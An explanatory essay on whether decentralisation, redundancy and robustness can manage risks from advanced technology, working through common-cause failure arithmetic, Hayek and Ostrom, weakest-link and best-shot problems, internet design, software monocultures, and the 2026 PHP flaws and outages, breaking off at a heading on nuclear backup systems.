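# Decentralisation, redundancy and robustness as principles for managing the risks of advanced technology

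## What the terms mean and what the two sides claim

Decentralisation, redundancy and robustness help a system keep working when something goes wrong. Engineers build them into aircraft and power stations, economists look for them in markets, and political theorists defend them in constitutions. People disagree about whether a society can rely on them to handle technologies that could cause very large-scale harm, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence.

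On the *distributed view*, many independent, self-organising parts with overlapping functions manage technology risks better than one controller does. On the *concentrated view*, some technology risks can be managed only by a single authority, or one tightly coordinated body, that follows a precisely specified policy. Both sides want a *human-compatible outcome*, a future in which people survive and what they value still shapes events. The same person can hold one view about software bugs and the other about hydrogen bombs.

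### Five words that people run together

Suppose a town bakes its own bread, and one winter night the electricity fails for two days.

*Redundancy* means having more parts that can do a job than the job needs, so that the job still gets done if one part fails. A bakery with two electric ovens has redundancy if either oven could bake all the bread the town needs, but a power cut would stop both.

*Robustness* means continuing to work under a shock. A bakery with a single wood-fired oven has no redundancy, but it keeps baking through a power cut. A claim of robustness needs to specify the shock, because the same bakery stops baking if its oven cracks, and an owner without savings may never start again.

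*Resilience* means absorbing a shock, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. For example, a power cut stops a baker's only electric oven, and she loses two days' trade. She uses her savings to reopen on the third day and later buys a generator. She had no spare oven and no protection against the power cut, but she recovered and is better prepared for another one.

One owner decides everything in each of these bakeries. *Decentralisation* means spreading power, knowledge or safeguards over several parts that can act without asking a superior. If the town has five bakeries, each with its own owner, one electric oven and just enough capacity for its own street, its bread supply is decentralised. But no bakery has spare capacity to cover for another, and a power cut would stop all five ovens. The owners' choices may also fit together badly, for example if all five bake rye on Monday.

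*Self-organisation* means order that arises from local decisions without a central plan. For example, the staff of a bakery may settle among themselves who kneads and who serves. This does not make the bakery decentralised or give it redundancy, because one owner still keeps all the power and there is only one oven.

The most important mistake for technology policy is to assume that a decentralised system is robust. If five separately owned bakeries depend on the same electricity grid, a grid failure would stop all of them from making bread.

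### The arithmetic of spare parts

The case for redundancy starts from the fact that if *n* units fail independently, each with probability *q*, they all fail with probability *q*ⁿ. With *q* = 0.01, two units both fail with probability 0.0001 and three with probability 0.000001. Each extra unit cuts the risk a hundredfold, so adding units appears to be an easy way to make a system safe.

Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if one unit's failure doesn't change the chance that the next one fails. A *common-cause failure* is one event that disables several supposedly independent parts at once. In *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides on reliability engineering, Rausand distinguishes the root cause, which explains why a unit failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why the same thing happened to its neighbours. Looking for coupling factors means looking for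 similarities, such as a shared design, software, maintenance crew, set of written procedures or room. A *monoculture*, meaning wide use of the same component so that one flaw exposes everyone, is a coupling factor on the scale of an industry or a society.

Engineers most often put a number on this with the beta-factor model. It splits a unit's failures into two groups. A share β comes from causes that hit every unit in the group together, and the remaining share, 1 − β, comes from causes peculiar to the one unit. A pair of units can then fail in two ways. Each may fail for its own reasons, with probability ((1 − β)*q*)², or a shared cause may take out both, with probability β*q*. Adding the two gives a close approximation:

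P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)*q*)² + β*q*

If *q* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, so that one failure in ten has a shared cause, the first term is 0.009², or 0.000081, and the second is 0.001. The pair's probability of failure is then about 0.0011, which is about eleven times the 0.0001 from the simple multiplication. Nearly all of that probability comes from the shared cause.

A third unit hardly helps. It shrinks the first term to less than a millionth but leaves the second unchanged, so the total falls only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. Adding more units can never bring it below β*q*. Halving β to 0.05, however, lowers the original pair's total to about 0.0006. Once there are two or three units, spending money on making them different from one another improves safety more than adding units does for the same money.

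A β of 0.1 is towards the pessimistic end for equipment inside a plant. *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, offers it as a conservative value for a first screening, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) describes it as presumably conservative. Rausand reports that a standard industrial checklist yields values between 0.01 and 0.1 for sensors and for the devices that carry out a shutdown. But even a β of 0.01 doubles the pair's failure probability, from 0.0001 to about 0.0002.

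The model assumes that a shared cause disables either one unit or all of them, a crude simplification that matters for anything larger than a plant. Operating records contain many partial failures, so the NRC manual treats the model as fairly accurate for up to three or four units and too pessimistic beyond that. A society has thousands of hospitals and millions of computers, and a shared flaw will usually spare some of them. The model also leaves out cascades, in which one unit fails, its load shifts to its neighbours and they fail in turn.

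Diversity is the obvious remedy. The IAEA guidance generally treats fully diverse components as not susceptible to common causes, but warns that different machines can contain identical parts. Two pumps with different motors, for example, may be otherwise identical. Timing is another remedy. In Rausand's example, slowly rising humidity makes all the gas detectors in a room more likely to fail, but the failures may be far apart, so a technician who tests the detectors regularly has a chance to find the first failure and investigate its cause. The NRC manual makes a similar point about maintenance. If a crew services three pumps a month apart and tests each one a month after its service, it will probably discover a botched repair on the first pump before repeating it on the third.

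### The distributed view

As premises and a conclusion, the distributed view runs as follows.

1. The knowledge that people need in order to notice and handle a technological shock lies scattered among many of them, and it changes faster than any centre can collect it.
2. Every part of a system fails sometimes, a central controller included. Where parts overlap and fail separately, one can take over from another.
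3. Independent decision centres can coordinate through signals and shared rules, without a commander.
4. Therefore many independent, self-organising parts with overlapping functions will manage technology risks better than one controller.

The first premise derives from the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which is about economic planning. Hayek argued that everybody plans, and that the dispute is over whether one authority should plan for the whole economy or many people should plan separately. In his view, the answer depends on which arrangement makes fuller use of what people know. Much of that knowledge concerns particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle, which steamer is about to sail half empty, or who has surplus stock when a delivery fails. A planner cannot get it from statistics, because statisticians make their totals by lumping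 together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may determine the right decision. Goods keep flowing, in Hayek's phrase, through "B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver", which involves both redundancy and self-organisation.

Decentralisation was only half of Hayek's answer. The person on the spot also has to learn enough about the rest of the world to fit their decisions to it, and Hayek relied on prices to convey that information. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and tin users everywhere economise, though most never learn what happened or where.

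Hayek's argument has two gaps when applied to dangerous technology. First, prices reflect scarcity, but no equivalent signal reflects danger. A laboratory that skimps on containment lowers its costs, while strangers who are not party to any transaction bear the risk. Second, Hayek wrote that the market's adjustments are never perfect, and that the marvel is that people move in the right direction. That is good enough for tin, because a firm that uses too much one month can use less the next, but the harm from a dangerous technology may not be correctable afterwards.

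The third premise owes most to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people govern shared resources and public services. *Polycentric governance* means governance by several overlapping decision centres that act independently and adjust to one another under shared rules. Independent centres form a system only when they take account of one another, make agreements and have a forum for resolving disputes.

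One of Ostrom's early cases was a groundwater basin on the Californian coast. Water companies and city utilities had pumped so much that sea water was coming in. No single body was in charge. The users bargained in a private association, fought in court, and asked the legislature and the voters for a special district to refill the basin. Ostrom and her colleagues later compared American police forces and found no case in which a large centralised department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods across a range of measures. They also found that efficiency was higher where only a few producers ran the radio communications and the crime laboratories, so the best arrangement pooled only some functions.

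This is good evidence against the assumption that many authorities must mean chaos. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe, because a badly run police department harms only one district, and residents can compare it with a neighbouring one and demand changes. Even for the problems this research covers, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) observe in *Empirical research on polycentric governance* that most studies give only a brief snapshot, and that researchers know little about how polycentric arrangements affect people's ability to solve collective problems over the long term.

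### The concentrated view

The concentrated view has the same form.

1. Some errors cannot be undone.
2. For some risks, the worst actor sets the result, however careful the others are.
3. Human-compatible outcomes are a small target among the futures that a powerful technology makes possible, and undirected competition will miss it.
4. Therefore, for technologies with these features, only one authority or one tightly coordinated body, following a precisely specified policy, can secure a human-compatible outcome.

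The first premise challenges the distributed view's strongest point, which is that markets, courts and neighbouring cities all learn by trial and error. That requires a second try, and some acts do not allow one. A pathogen that is spreading between people cannot be put back in storage, and a company that releases an *open-weight model*, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, cannot take back the copies.

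The second premise also has a formula, the counterpart of *q*ⁿ. If each of *n* independent actors has a probability *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.01, the risk is 1 per cent for one actor, almost 10 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for a hundred. Independence, which made spare ovens valuable, reduces safety here because each new actor adds another chance of disaster. How much damage one bad actor can do depends on the *offence-defence balance*, meaning how hard it is to attack with a technology compared with defending against it. Where defence is easy, *p* for a serious disaster stays small, and the distributed view can remain workable even when *n* is large.

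The third premise is the most contestable. Its supporters argue that competition rewards things like market share and military strength, which only partly match what people value. This mismatch does limited damage when a technology is weak, but a very powerful technology could let the winners reshape the world around aims that nobody would have chosen. Supporters conclude that someone has to choose the aims and guide development towards them. In the extreme case, this would be done by what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can solve global coordination problems and prevent threats to its supremacy. The opposite is a *multipolar world*, in which several independent powers or AI systems have comparable capabilities.

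But a controller with a slightly wrong specification also misses a small target, and by then it has removed the rivals who might have pointed out the error. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, a single policy is a system with β = 1, so any fault in it is present everywhere. Defenders of concentration can answer that a body with no competitors has time to check its specification, while a race leaves no such time. The premises don't settle whether such a body would use the time well, which is an empirical question.

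Hayek conceded part of this argument. He allowed that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to hold scientific knowledge, although somebody then has to choose the experts. A safety authority needs scientific knowledge, such as how weapons-grade uranium behaves, and a committee can have all of it. But the authority also needs local knowledge, such as that the alarm on a particular freezer has been broken since Tuesday.

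### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The two views would be easier to reconcile if one could tell in advance which risks suit which view. A 1983 paper by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, *From weakest-link to best-shot*, supplied a tool for this, although its subject was public goods, which everyone in a community shares. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what the members contribute. Hirshleifer described two other rules. In a *weakest-link problem*, the worst contribution determines the result, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. In a *best-shot problem*, the best single contribution determines it, as when any one person's success wins the prize for all.

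Three countries facing a dangerous virus have tasks of each kind. If they pool a stock of protective masks, their contributions add up. If each holds samples of the virus, it will most likely escape from the country with the worst containment. If each is looking for a vaccine, one good vaccine is enough for everybody. Suppose their efforts are 2, 5 and 9 on a common scale.

| Task | Rule | Three countries (2, 5, 9) | A fourth joins with effort 1 | A fourth joins with effort 12 |
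|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of masks | Sum | 16 | 17 | 28 |
| Containing samples | Weakest link | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Finding a vaccine | Best shot | 9 | 9 | 12 |

The three rules predict where each view should hold. Under the best-shot rule, one success is enough, so another independent attempt can help and can't make the result worse. The distributed view should do well here. Under the weakest-link rule, one failure is enough, so another independent party can't improve the result and may make it worse for everyone. The concentrated view therefore has a case for limiting the number of parties or imposing a minimum standard. Sums fall in between, because every contribution counts but no single one is decisive, and the worry is that people will contribute too little.

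Hirshleifer complicated this prediction by showing that, compared with the sum rule, people's tendency to provide too little is considerably milder for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot goods. If all three countries start at an effort of 5 and one cuts back to 4, the total under the sum rule falls from 15 to 14, and the country that cut back hardly notices. Under the best-shot rule the result stays at 5, so each country is tempted to wait for another to make the effort. Under the weakest-link rule the result drops to 4 for everyone, including the country that cut back. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in experiments where people contributed in turn, and the participants' behaviour strongly confirmed it.

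A weakest-link task does not by itself justify a world authority. If every party wants the result and can afford its share, each has good reason to contribute without being made to. The concentrated view depends on there being a party that is too poor to keep up, does not believe in the danger, or wants the disaster. Richer neighbours can help a poor party, and evidence may persuade one that doubts the danger. Malice is harder to deal with, and a model that assumes everyone values the good does not cover it. Best-shot tasks have the opposite problem, because many independent teams ought to attempt them but, without shared funding, there may be none.

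### Three questions for any technology

How independent the parts are depends on how much they share, such as suppliers, software, training, assumptions or a power grid. The number of firms, laboratories or governments is a poor guide to this. The formula represents the degree of sharing as β. Nobody has a checklist that yields a number for β in social systems, so the evidence has to come from past failures and from asking which parts a single flaw would affect.

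Whether errors can be corrected depends on whether the time between the first failure and the last is longer than the time people need to notice, understand and repair the problem. If humidity slowly disables a set of gas detectors, a technician has time to fix them before they all fail. If everything fails within an hour, or if the first failure is already the disaster, resilience cannot help and prevention is the only protection.

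Both views need someone to set shared rules. Californian water users had a court and a legislature to turn to, and Hayek's traders need someone to enforce their contracts, so the distributed view includes some common authority. Supporters of the concentrated view have to specify who writes the policy and who can overrule the writer. A rule that binds everyone can strengthen the weakest link, but if the rule is mistaken, everyone will make the same mistake. It therefore matters a good deal whether anyone outside the rule-making body can find the error and get it changed.

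## The internet and the software that runs on it

Supporters of the distributed view often cite the internet, because nobody runs it as a whole and it keeps working when parts of it fail. Its design came partly from a military problem. Around 1960, long-distance calls in the United States passed through a limited number of switching centres. A Soviet missile attack on them could have left the president unable to order retaliation, or to call it off. *On Distributed Communications* (1964), a series of studies by Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, proposed a network that could survive such an attack.

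### Baran's network

Baran compared three network layouts. In a centralised network, every station connects only to one hub, so destroying the hub cuts everyone off. In what he called a decentralised network, several connected hubs each serve the stations around them, but an enemy can still break up the network by destroying a handful of sites. A distributed network has no hubs. Each station connects to its neighbours, like the knots in a fishing net, so a message can travel by many routes.

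Baran measured the supply of spare routes by a *redundancy level*. Connecting *n* stations takes at least *n* − 1 lines, or about one per station, and he assigned a network with this minimum a level of one. A network with twice as many lines, such as a large square grid, has a level of two. Each station in the grid has four lines but shares each of them with a neighbour, which makes two lines per station.

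Baran then simulated attacks on an 18-by-18 grid of stations. Each station had the same chosen probability of destruction, and he counted how many could still reach the largest connected group. If an attack destroys half the stations, no wiring can keep more than half connected, so Baran looked at the additional loss, meaning stations that survived but had no route to the main group. At a redundancy level of about three, this loss was negligible even under very heavy attack. He concluded that three or four times the minimum number of lines would be enough and that more would add little. He also found that as attacks grew heavier, a network held together up to a certain point and then fell apart quickly.

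This is a modest requirement for survival, but it depends on how the stations fail. In Baran's simulation, bombs hit or missed each station independently, so β, the share of failures with a common cause, was zero. He also assumed that every surviving station would switch messages perfectly, so the simulation left out errors in the switching instructions, which all the stations would have shared.

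Nobody built Baran's network. The ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, began operating in 1969 and also cut messages into small blocks that travelled separately, but its sponsors mainly wanted to let researchers share scarce computers. As the internet grew out of it, thousands of organisations joined wherever it suited them, and some ended up with far more connections than others, so the internet also lacked the even mesh of Baran's design.

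### Does the internet have a weak centre?

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) studied how this unevenness affects robustness. They compared two artificial networks of equal size. In one, most nodes had a similar number of links. In the other, which they called scale-free, most nodes had few links and a small number had very many. They removed nodes and measured the average number of steps on the shortest path between the remaining nodes.

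Removing 5 per cent of a scale-free network's nodes at random did not lengthen the average path between the remaining nodes, but removing the best-connected 5 per cent doubled it. In the same test on a map of the real internet with 6,209 nodes, removing 2.5 per cent at random had no effect, while removing the best-connected 2.5 per cent more than tripled the average path. Removing about 3 per cent, again starting with the best-connected, broke the network into fragments. Nearly all the nodes have few links, so a random failure will nearly always hit one whose loss has little effect on the network.

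If this were right, self-organisation would have produced a network that survives accidents but collapses under a well-aimed attack. Doyle, Alderson, Li and colleagues (2005) replied in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* that the real network of routers, the machines that pass traffic along, has no such weak core. A router can handle many slow connections or a few fast ones, but not many fast ones. Engineers therefore put the routers with the most connections at the edge, where they collect traffic from households and offices, and build the core from routers with a few fast links and alternative paths between them.

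Doyle and colleagues built several model networks that had the same set of connection counts for their routers but linked the routers differently. When the best-connected routers were in the middle, the network carried far less traffic and broke up if those routers failed. In the arrangement that engineers use, losing the best-connected router cut off only its local customers. The number of connections per router is therefore not enough to determine how fragile a network is. The map in the earlier study has another weakness as evidence, because each node was the whole network of a company or university. A large telephone company appears as a single node, but it has routers in many cities, and no single failure or attack would remove them all.

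Doyle and colleagues still found the internet fragile, but they located the fragility in the rules by which its machines cooperate. If a router stops working, its neighbours send traffic another way, but if it keeps running and sends out false or excessive messages, they may act on them. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing itself as the route to some of YouTube's addresses. The announcement leaked abroad, other networks accepted it, and for about two hours much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan and never reached YouTube.

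### Many operators, one set of rules

A router in Nairobi can pass data to one in Oslo without instructions from a central office, because both follow the same *protocol*, an exact set of shared rules for exchanging messages. For example, in the 1981 version of the Internet Protocol, every block of data begins with a header whose 17th to 20th bytes hold the destination address. A router built to put the address elsewhere could not have used the network.

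The internet therefore combines decentralised operation with a precisely specified policy, which is one of the two requirements of the concentrated view. It lacks the other, a single authority to carry the policy out. Volunteers in the Internet Engineering Task Force write the standards, and operators adopt them because a network that departs from them loses contact with the rest. The standards specify only how data travels, not what people send. This arrangement makes change slow. The task force published a successor to the 1981 protocol in 1995, and three decades later the old one is still in wide use.

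On 27 October 1980 a flaw in one shared rule left the whole ARPANET unusable for several hours, although almost all its machines were in good order. *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (Rosen, 1981) explains the failure. The nodes regularly sent one another numbered status reports, and each node kept the newest and passed it on. The numbers ran up to 63 and started again at 0, so the rule for deciding which of two reports was newer had to allow for the restart. A hardware fault dropped bits from one number, leaving three copies of a report numbered 8, 40 and 44. Under the rule, 44 was newer than 40, 40 newer than 8, and 8 newer than 44. The nodes therefore accepted and forwarded the three reports endlessly, which left no processing time for other work. Spare routes made the failure worse by giving the reports more ways to spread.

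### The monoculture argument

Desktop software has the same problem. Geer, Bace, Gutmann and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance had become a danger to national security. Windows ran on more than nine in ten desktop computers, so a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that could enter one could enter nearly all of them. They compared this to planting a whole country with one variety of a crop. They proposed, among other remedies, that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government. A trade association that included rivals of Microsoft published the paper, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

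To see what such a rule would achieve, suppose that each year attackers have a 10 per cent chance of finding a devastating flaw in any given operating system, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | All computers fail | Half fail | None fail | Average share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system everywhere | 10% | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Two systems, half each | 1% | 18% | 81% | 10% |

Diversity doesn't reduce the average loss, but it makes total failure a tenth as likely and at least some failure nearly twice as likely. A country gains from this if hospitals with working computers can take patients from those without. A company that keeps copies of its secrets on both systems loses, because a thief needs a flaw in only one of them. The table is also based on the assumption that separately written programs have separate flaws, which software engineers have tested and disputed.

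A monoculture is vulnerable to accidents as well as attacks. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that detects intruders. It runs deep inside the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends it small files describing new patterns of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these files made the Windows version look for a 21st item in a list of 20, and reading past the end of the list crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines that had received it crashed again at every restart, and technicians had to delete the file from them by hand.

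Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. They belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the next five days. Market share is therefore a poor measure of exposure, which depends on how many people rely on the machines that share the flaw.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file passed the company's checks because the program that validated such files also wrongly expected 21 items. CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version behind. But it sent the pattern files to everyone at once, because they were meant to stop new attacks quickly. The company has since begun releasing those in stages as well.

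### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that web servers use to build pages. The security company Wiz estimates that it powers about 70 per cent of the world's websites (ConsumerAffairs, *Critical PHP flaws prompt urgent warning for website owners*, 2026). On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker take control of a server without a password. The flaws were in PHP itself, so even websites with no faults in their own code were exposed.

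The faulty PHP code was public and had been there for many years. ConsumerAffairs traces the flaws back to version 5.4, while the European Union's cyber-emergency team, according to ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (2026), warned that they might affect every version since 2004. Wiz's researchers, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), said that turning the flaws into a working attack had been at the edge of human ability, and that frontier AI models had lowered the barrier substantially. A second company, Calif, independently found a critical flaw using one of the same AI models as Wiz. If two friendly teams could find such flaws with AI, a hostile team could too, which is one reason people disagree over who should have access to such models.

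The maintainers had planned a coordinated release and given the fixes to distributors of the Linux operating system in advance. On 20 October somebody leaked the details and a working attack tool. The maintainers brought the release forward by a day, and attacks began within hours, as IBTimes UK reported in *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* (2026). The British and American authorities advised organisations to install the fixes or take their systems offline. According to IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*, which cites the World Economic Forum, the emergency affected banks, airlines, telecoms companies and government services, as well as Wikipedia and parts of the BBC.

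The software was a monoculture, but many separate owners were responsible for repairing it, which combined the disadvantages of uniformity and divided responsibility. Scans found about 884,000 internet-facing machines running PHP 8.1 or older, which the project no longer supports as standard. The maintainers made special repairs for some of these old versions, but none for version 7.3 and earlier. One widely used source of PHP packages depends on volunteers and had no update on the day of the release. By contrast, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, could put a first set of defences in front of all its customers, including those who pay nothing. Its filters gave owners more time to install the repairs, but they covered only the known methods of attack, and attackers soon began altering their methods to get past them.

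### The outages of 12 to 17 November

Three weeks later a run of failures hit large American organisations. The first and widest was at Microsoft, whose Microsoft 365 service provides email, documents and video calls to hundreds of millions of people. Reports of its length range from nearly 20 hours (ABP Live's *Microsoft Reveals What Triggered 20-Hour Outlook, Teams, Microsoft 365 Outage*, 2026) to more than a day (Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours*). Microsoft's preliminary report, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*, puts the active impact between 16:20 UTC on 12 November and 16:10 UTC on 13 November, or 23 hours and 50 minutes. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), the company declared the incident resolved at 04:15 UTC on 14 November. The longer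 figures may therefore include the clean-up.

The trouble started in the gateway servers, which pass users' requests to the services. In July Microsoft had begun installing a fix on these servers that contained a defect. Under certain kinds of traffic, the defect made parts of the software block one another until the server stopped responding. Microsoft had released the fix in stages over several weeks and then run it worldwide for more than three months without any sign of trouble. Its tests had missed the defect because they used different traffic and weaker machines, and the defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores.

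Microsoft has two gateway systems so that many services can move from one to the other. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes the company describing them as "independent and heterogeneous". About 15 hours before the outage, the video-call service Teams moved to the primary gateway, joining the email service, Exchange Online. Nearly 14 per cent of that gateway's servers were already offline for an unrelated reason. Neither event would normally have mattered, but together, at the busiest time of the American day, they set off the defect.

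The system then redirected traffic from the failed servers to the working ones, causing a kind of cascade that the beta-factor model leaves out. If traffic spreads evenly, losing 14 per cent of servers raises the load on each remaining server by about 16 per cent, which Microsoft had the capacity to handle, while losing 80 per cent raises it to five times the usual level. More than 80 per cent of the gateway's servers stopped responding in less than two hours, and a separate fault disabled the barriers that should have confined the problem to one group of servers.

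Redundancy both helped to start the outage and shortened it for some users. Teams and the file services could switch to other infrastructure and recovered early, but email stayed down longer, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage*. Engineers restarted servers, but these soon failed again under the backlog of requests, and the company's normal tools could not quickly reverse a change that was months old. British hospitals cancelled some operations and some staff went back to paper records, as IBTimes Australia reported in *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Microsoft now plans to make its failure zones smaller and partition the gateway's capacity, a move towards Baran's layout within a single company, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

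On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide for about four hours. This time the faulty machine kept running and flooded other equipment with traffic, much as in the ARPANET failure of 1980. A technician was installing a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of a change from copper lines to fibre. Older equipment on the network began receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Controllers at 17 of the 22 regional centres reported intermittent radar and communications, at times on both their primary and backup lines, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). The backup lines gave little protection because they were exposed to the same traffic.

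Those involved disagree about the cause. In testimony reported in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, blamed improper configuration and a bad installation. In his preliminary account, a fault in the fibre line stopped the router from configuring itself, the technician forced the installation through, and the flood started on the backup copper line. L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, one made by Cisco and the other by Juniper. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed the vendor and said the router was sound, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. Cisco's own review found that the two types can work together if properly integrated, and that L3Harris had been slow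 to detect the instability, according to Wall Street Journal reporting carried in the Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*.

The FAA contained the danger because it had a safe state to fall back on. Aircraft already in the air continued to land safely, and the rest stayed on the ground. This was disruptive, and airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop.

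The other four failures were smaller, and the organisations have explained less about them:

- JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had trouble processing transactions on 16 November. It blamed a software bug in hardware on its own premises, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* cites an FBI official who traced the problem to a software release that the bank had made the same day.
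- United Airlines lost several applications that its pilots use for 30 minutes, which affected fewer than 150 flights. It cited a technical issue, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*.
- Apple attributed its disruption to an internal update.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, had a problem with its classified network on 17 November. It reported "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance", in words that Singh quotes in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*.

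### Were rushed patches to blame?

Software companies were issuing far more patches, or repairs, than usual in late 2026 because AI models were finding so many flaws. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month a year earlier, according to a count by the security firm Qualys cited in The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). It had fixed about 1,400 in October.

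Several well-placed people linked the outages to this rush. Yuval Itzchakov, the technology chief of a security company, told Reuters that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said she suspected that multiple patches had caused the NSA's outage. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, relays a newspaper report, based on unnamed sources, that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed patches caused the outages. Stanciuc's outlet had not verified the report.

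These are judgements about what is likely, and the two best-documented failures don't support them. Microsoft's defect was in a fix that had gone through weeks of staged release and months of use. The FAA's contractor was replacing copper lines that were due to be discontinued. JPMorgan Chase and Apple had both just changed their software, but neither has said whether the change fixed a security flaw. The NSA's maintenance may or may not have included patches, and United's explanation gives no detail.

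Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee on 18 November that there was so far no indication that the outages were related. In an interview the day before, he had linked the disruptions to companies patching on a much larger scale. Both statements can be true, because more frequent changes could have made an accident more likely at each of the six organisations, and several outages in one week less surprising, without a single event disabling them all. The evidence made public by early December neither confirms nor rules out this explanation.

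### Sending out the cure

A company that can update every copy of its software can fix a security flaw everywhere within hours, but it can also break every copy just as fast. The PHP emergency showed the danger of spreading a fix too slowly, while CrowdStrike's faulty file showed the danger of spreading a bad update too quickly. The usual compromise is staged release, in which a company installs an update on its own test machines, then on a small share of its customers' machines, and continues only if nothing breaks.

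A simple calculation shows when the wait is worthwhile. Let *f* be the probability that an update is harmful in a way that the first stage would reveal, and *O* the harm that it would do to each machine. Let *a* be the daily probability that attackers break into an unpatched machine, and *B* the harm of a break-in. A release spread evenly over *d* days leaves the average machine unprotected for *d*/2 days. Ignoring the few machines in the first stage, staging reduces the expected harm if

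*f* × *O* > *a* × (*d*/2) × *B*

Suppose that one update in a thousand is harmful, that each machine loses a day's work to a harmful update and ten days' work to a break-in, and that a staged release takes ten days, so that machines wait five days on average. Staging then saves 0.001 days' work per machine and loses 50*a*, where *a* is the daily risk of a break-in. If that risk is one in a million, staging is clearly right. If it is one in a hundred, as it might be in a week of mass attacks, the wait loses 500 times as much work as it saves. The break-even point is a daily risk of 1 in 50,000.

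The calculation omits two important factors. First, a million computers failing together do more harm than a million failing on different days, because none are left to take over the work. This favours staging. Second, attackers can compare the old software with the new to find out what the patch repairs, so the first stage of a release may reveal a hole that most machines still have. AI models that can turn a flaw into a working attack shorten the time defenders have to patch those machines.

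Staging also can't reveal a defect that lies dormant until unusual conditions arise, as Microsoft's did for more than three months, and the release system can itself fail. In September 2020 Microsoft meant to send an update of its sign-in service only to a test group, before releasing it to four more groups over several days. All the groups depended on the same release system, and a defect in it sent them the update at once. The automatic reversal failed too, because the release system had corrupted its own records, as ZDNet reported in *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage*.

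Only a few patches are urgent, so organisations can reserve the fast route for those. According to Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck, researchers had disclosed about 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, and attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or about one in 73. But defenders have to guess which flaws attackers will use, and the count includes only the attacks that someone noticed.

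Using several suppliers limits how far a bad update can spread, because no supplier reaches every machine. But the suppliers' products then have to work together, and no single supplier has designed the whole system. Examples include the FAA's two makes of router and the failure of Microsoft's worldwide network in January 2023, when a command on one router led all the others to recalculate their routes at the same time. The same command behaves differently on different devices, and Microsoft had not fully tested it on that one, according to ZDNet's *That big Microsoft 365, Teams, and Outlook outage?*. Someone has to pay for testing the combinations, and in the FAA's case the country relied on a single contractor for the integration.

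For a customer, a second supplier also means a second contract, staff who know both products and two sets of patches to install. During Microsoft's outage, one large Indian brokerage kept its email going because it had a backup, but it had none for Teams and found its client calls there harder to manage.

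## Backup safety systems in nuclear plants, arsenals and software

A reactor's core can melt if it loses cooling for a day. Designers of dangerous systems therefore install backups for almost everything, and they usually add more after an accident. Social scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether the extra backups make these systems safer.

### Perrow's normal accidents

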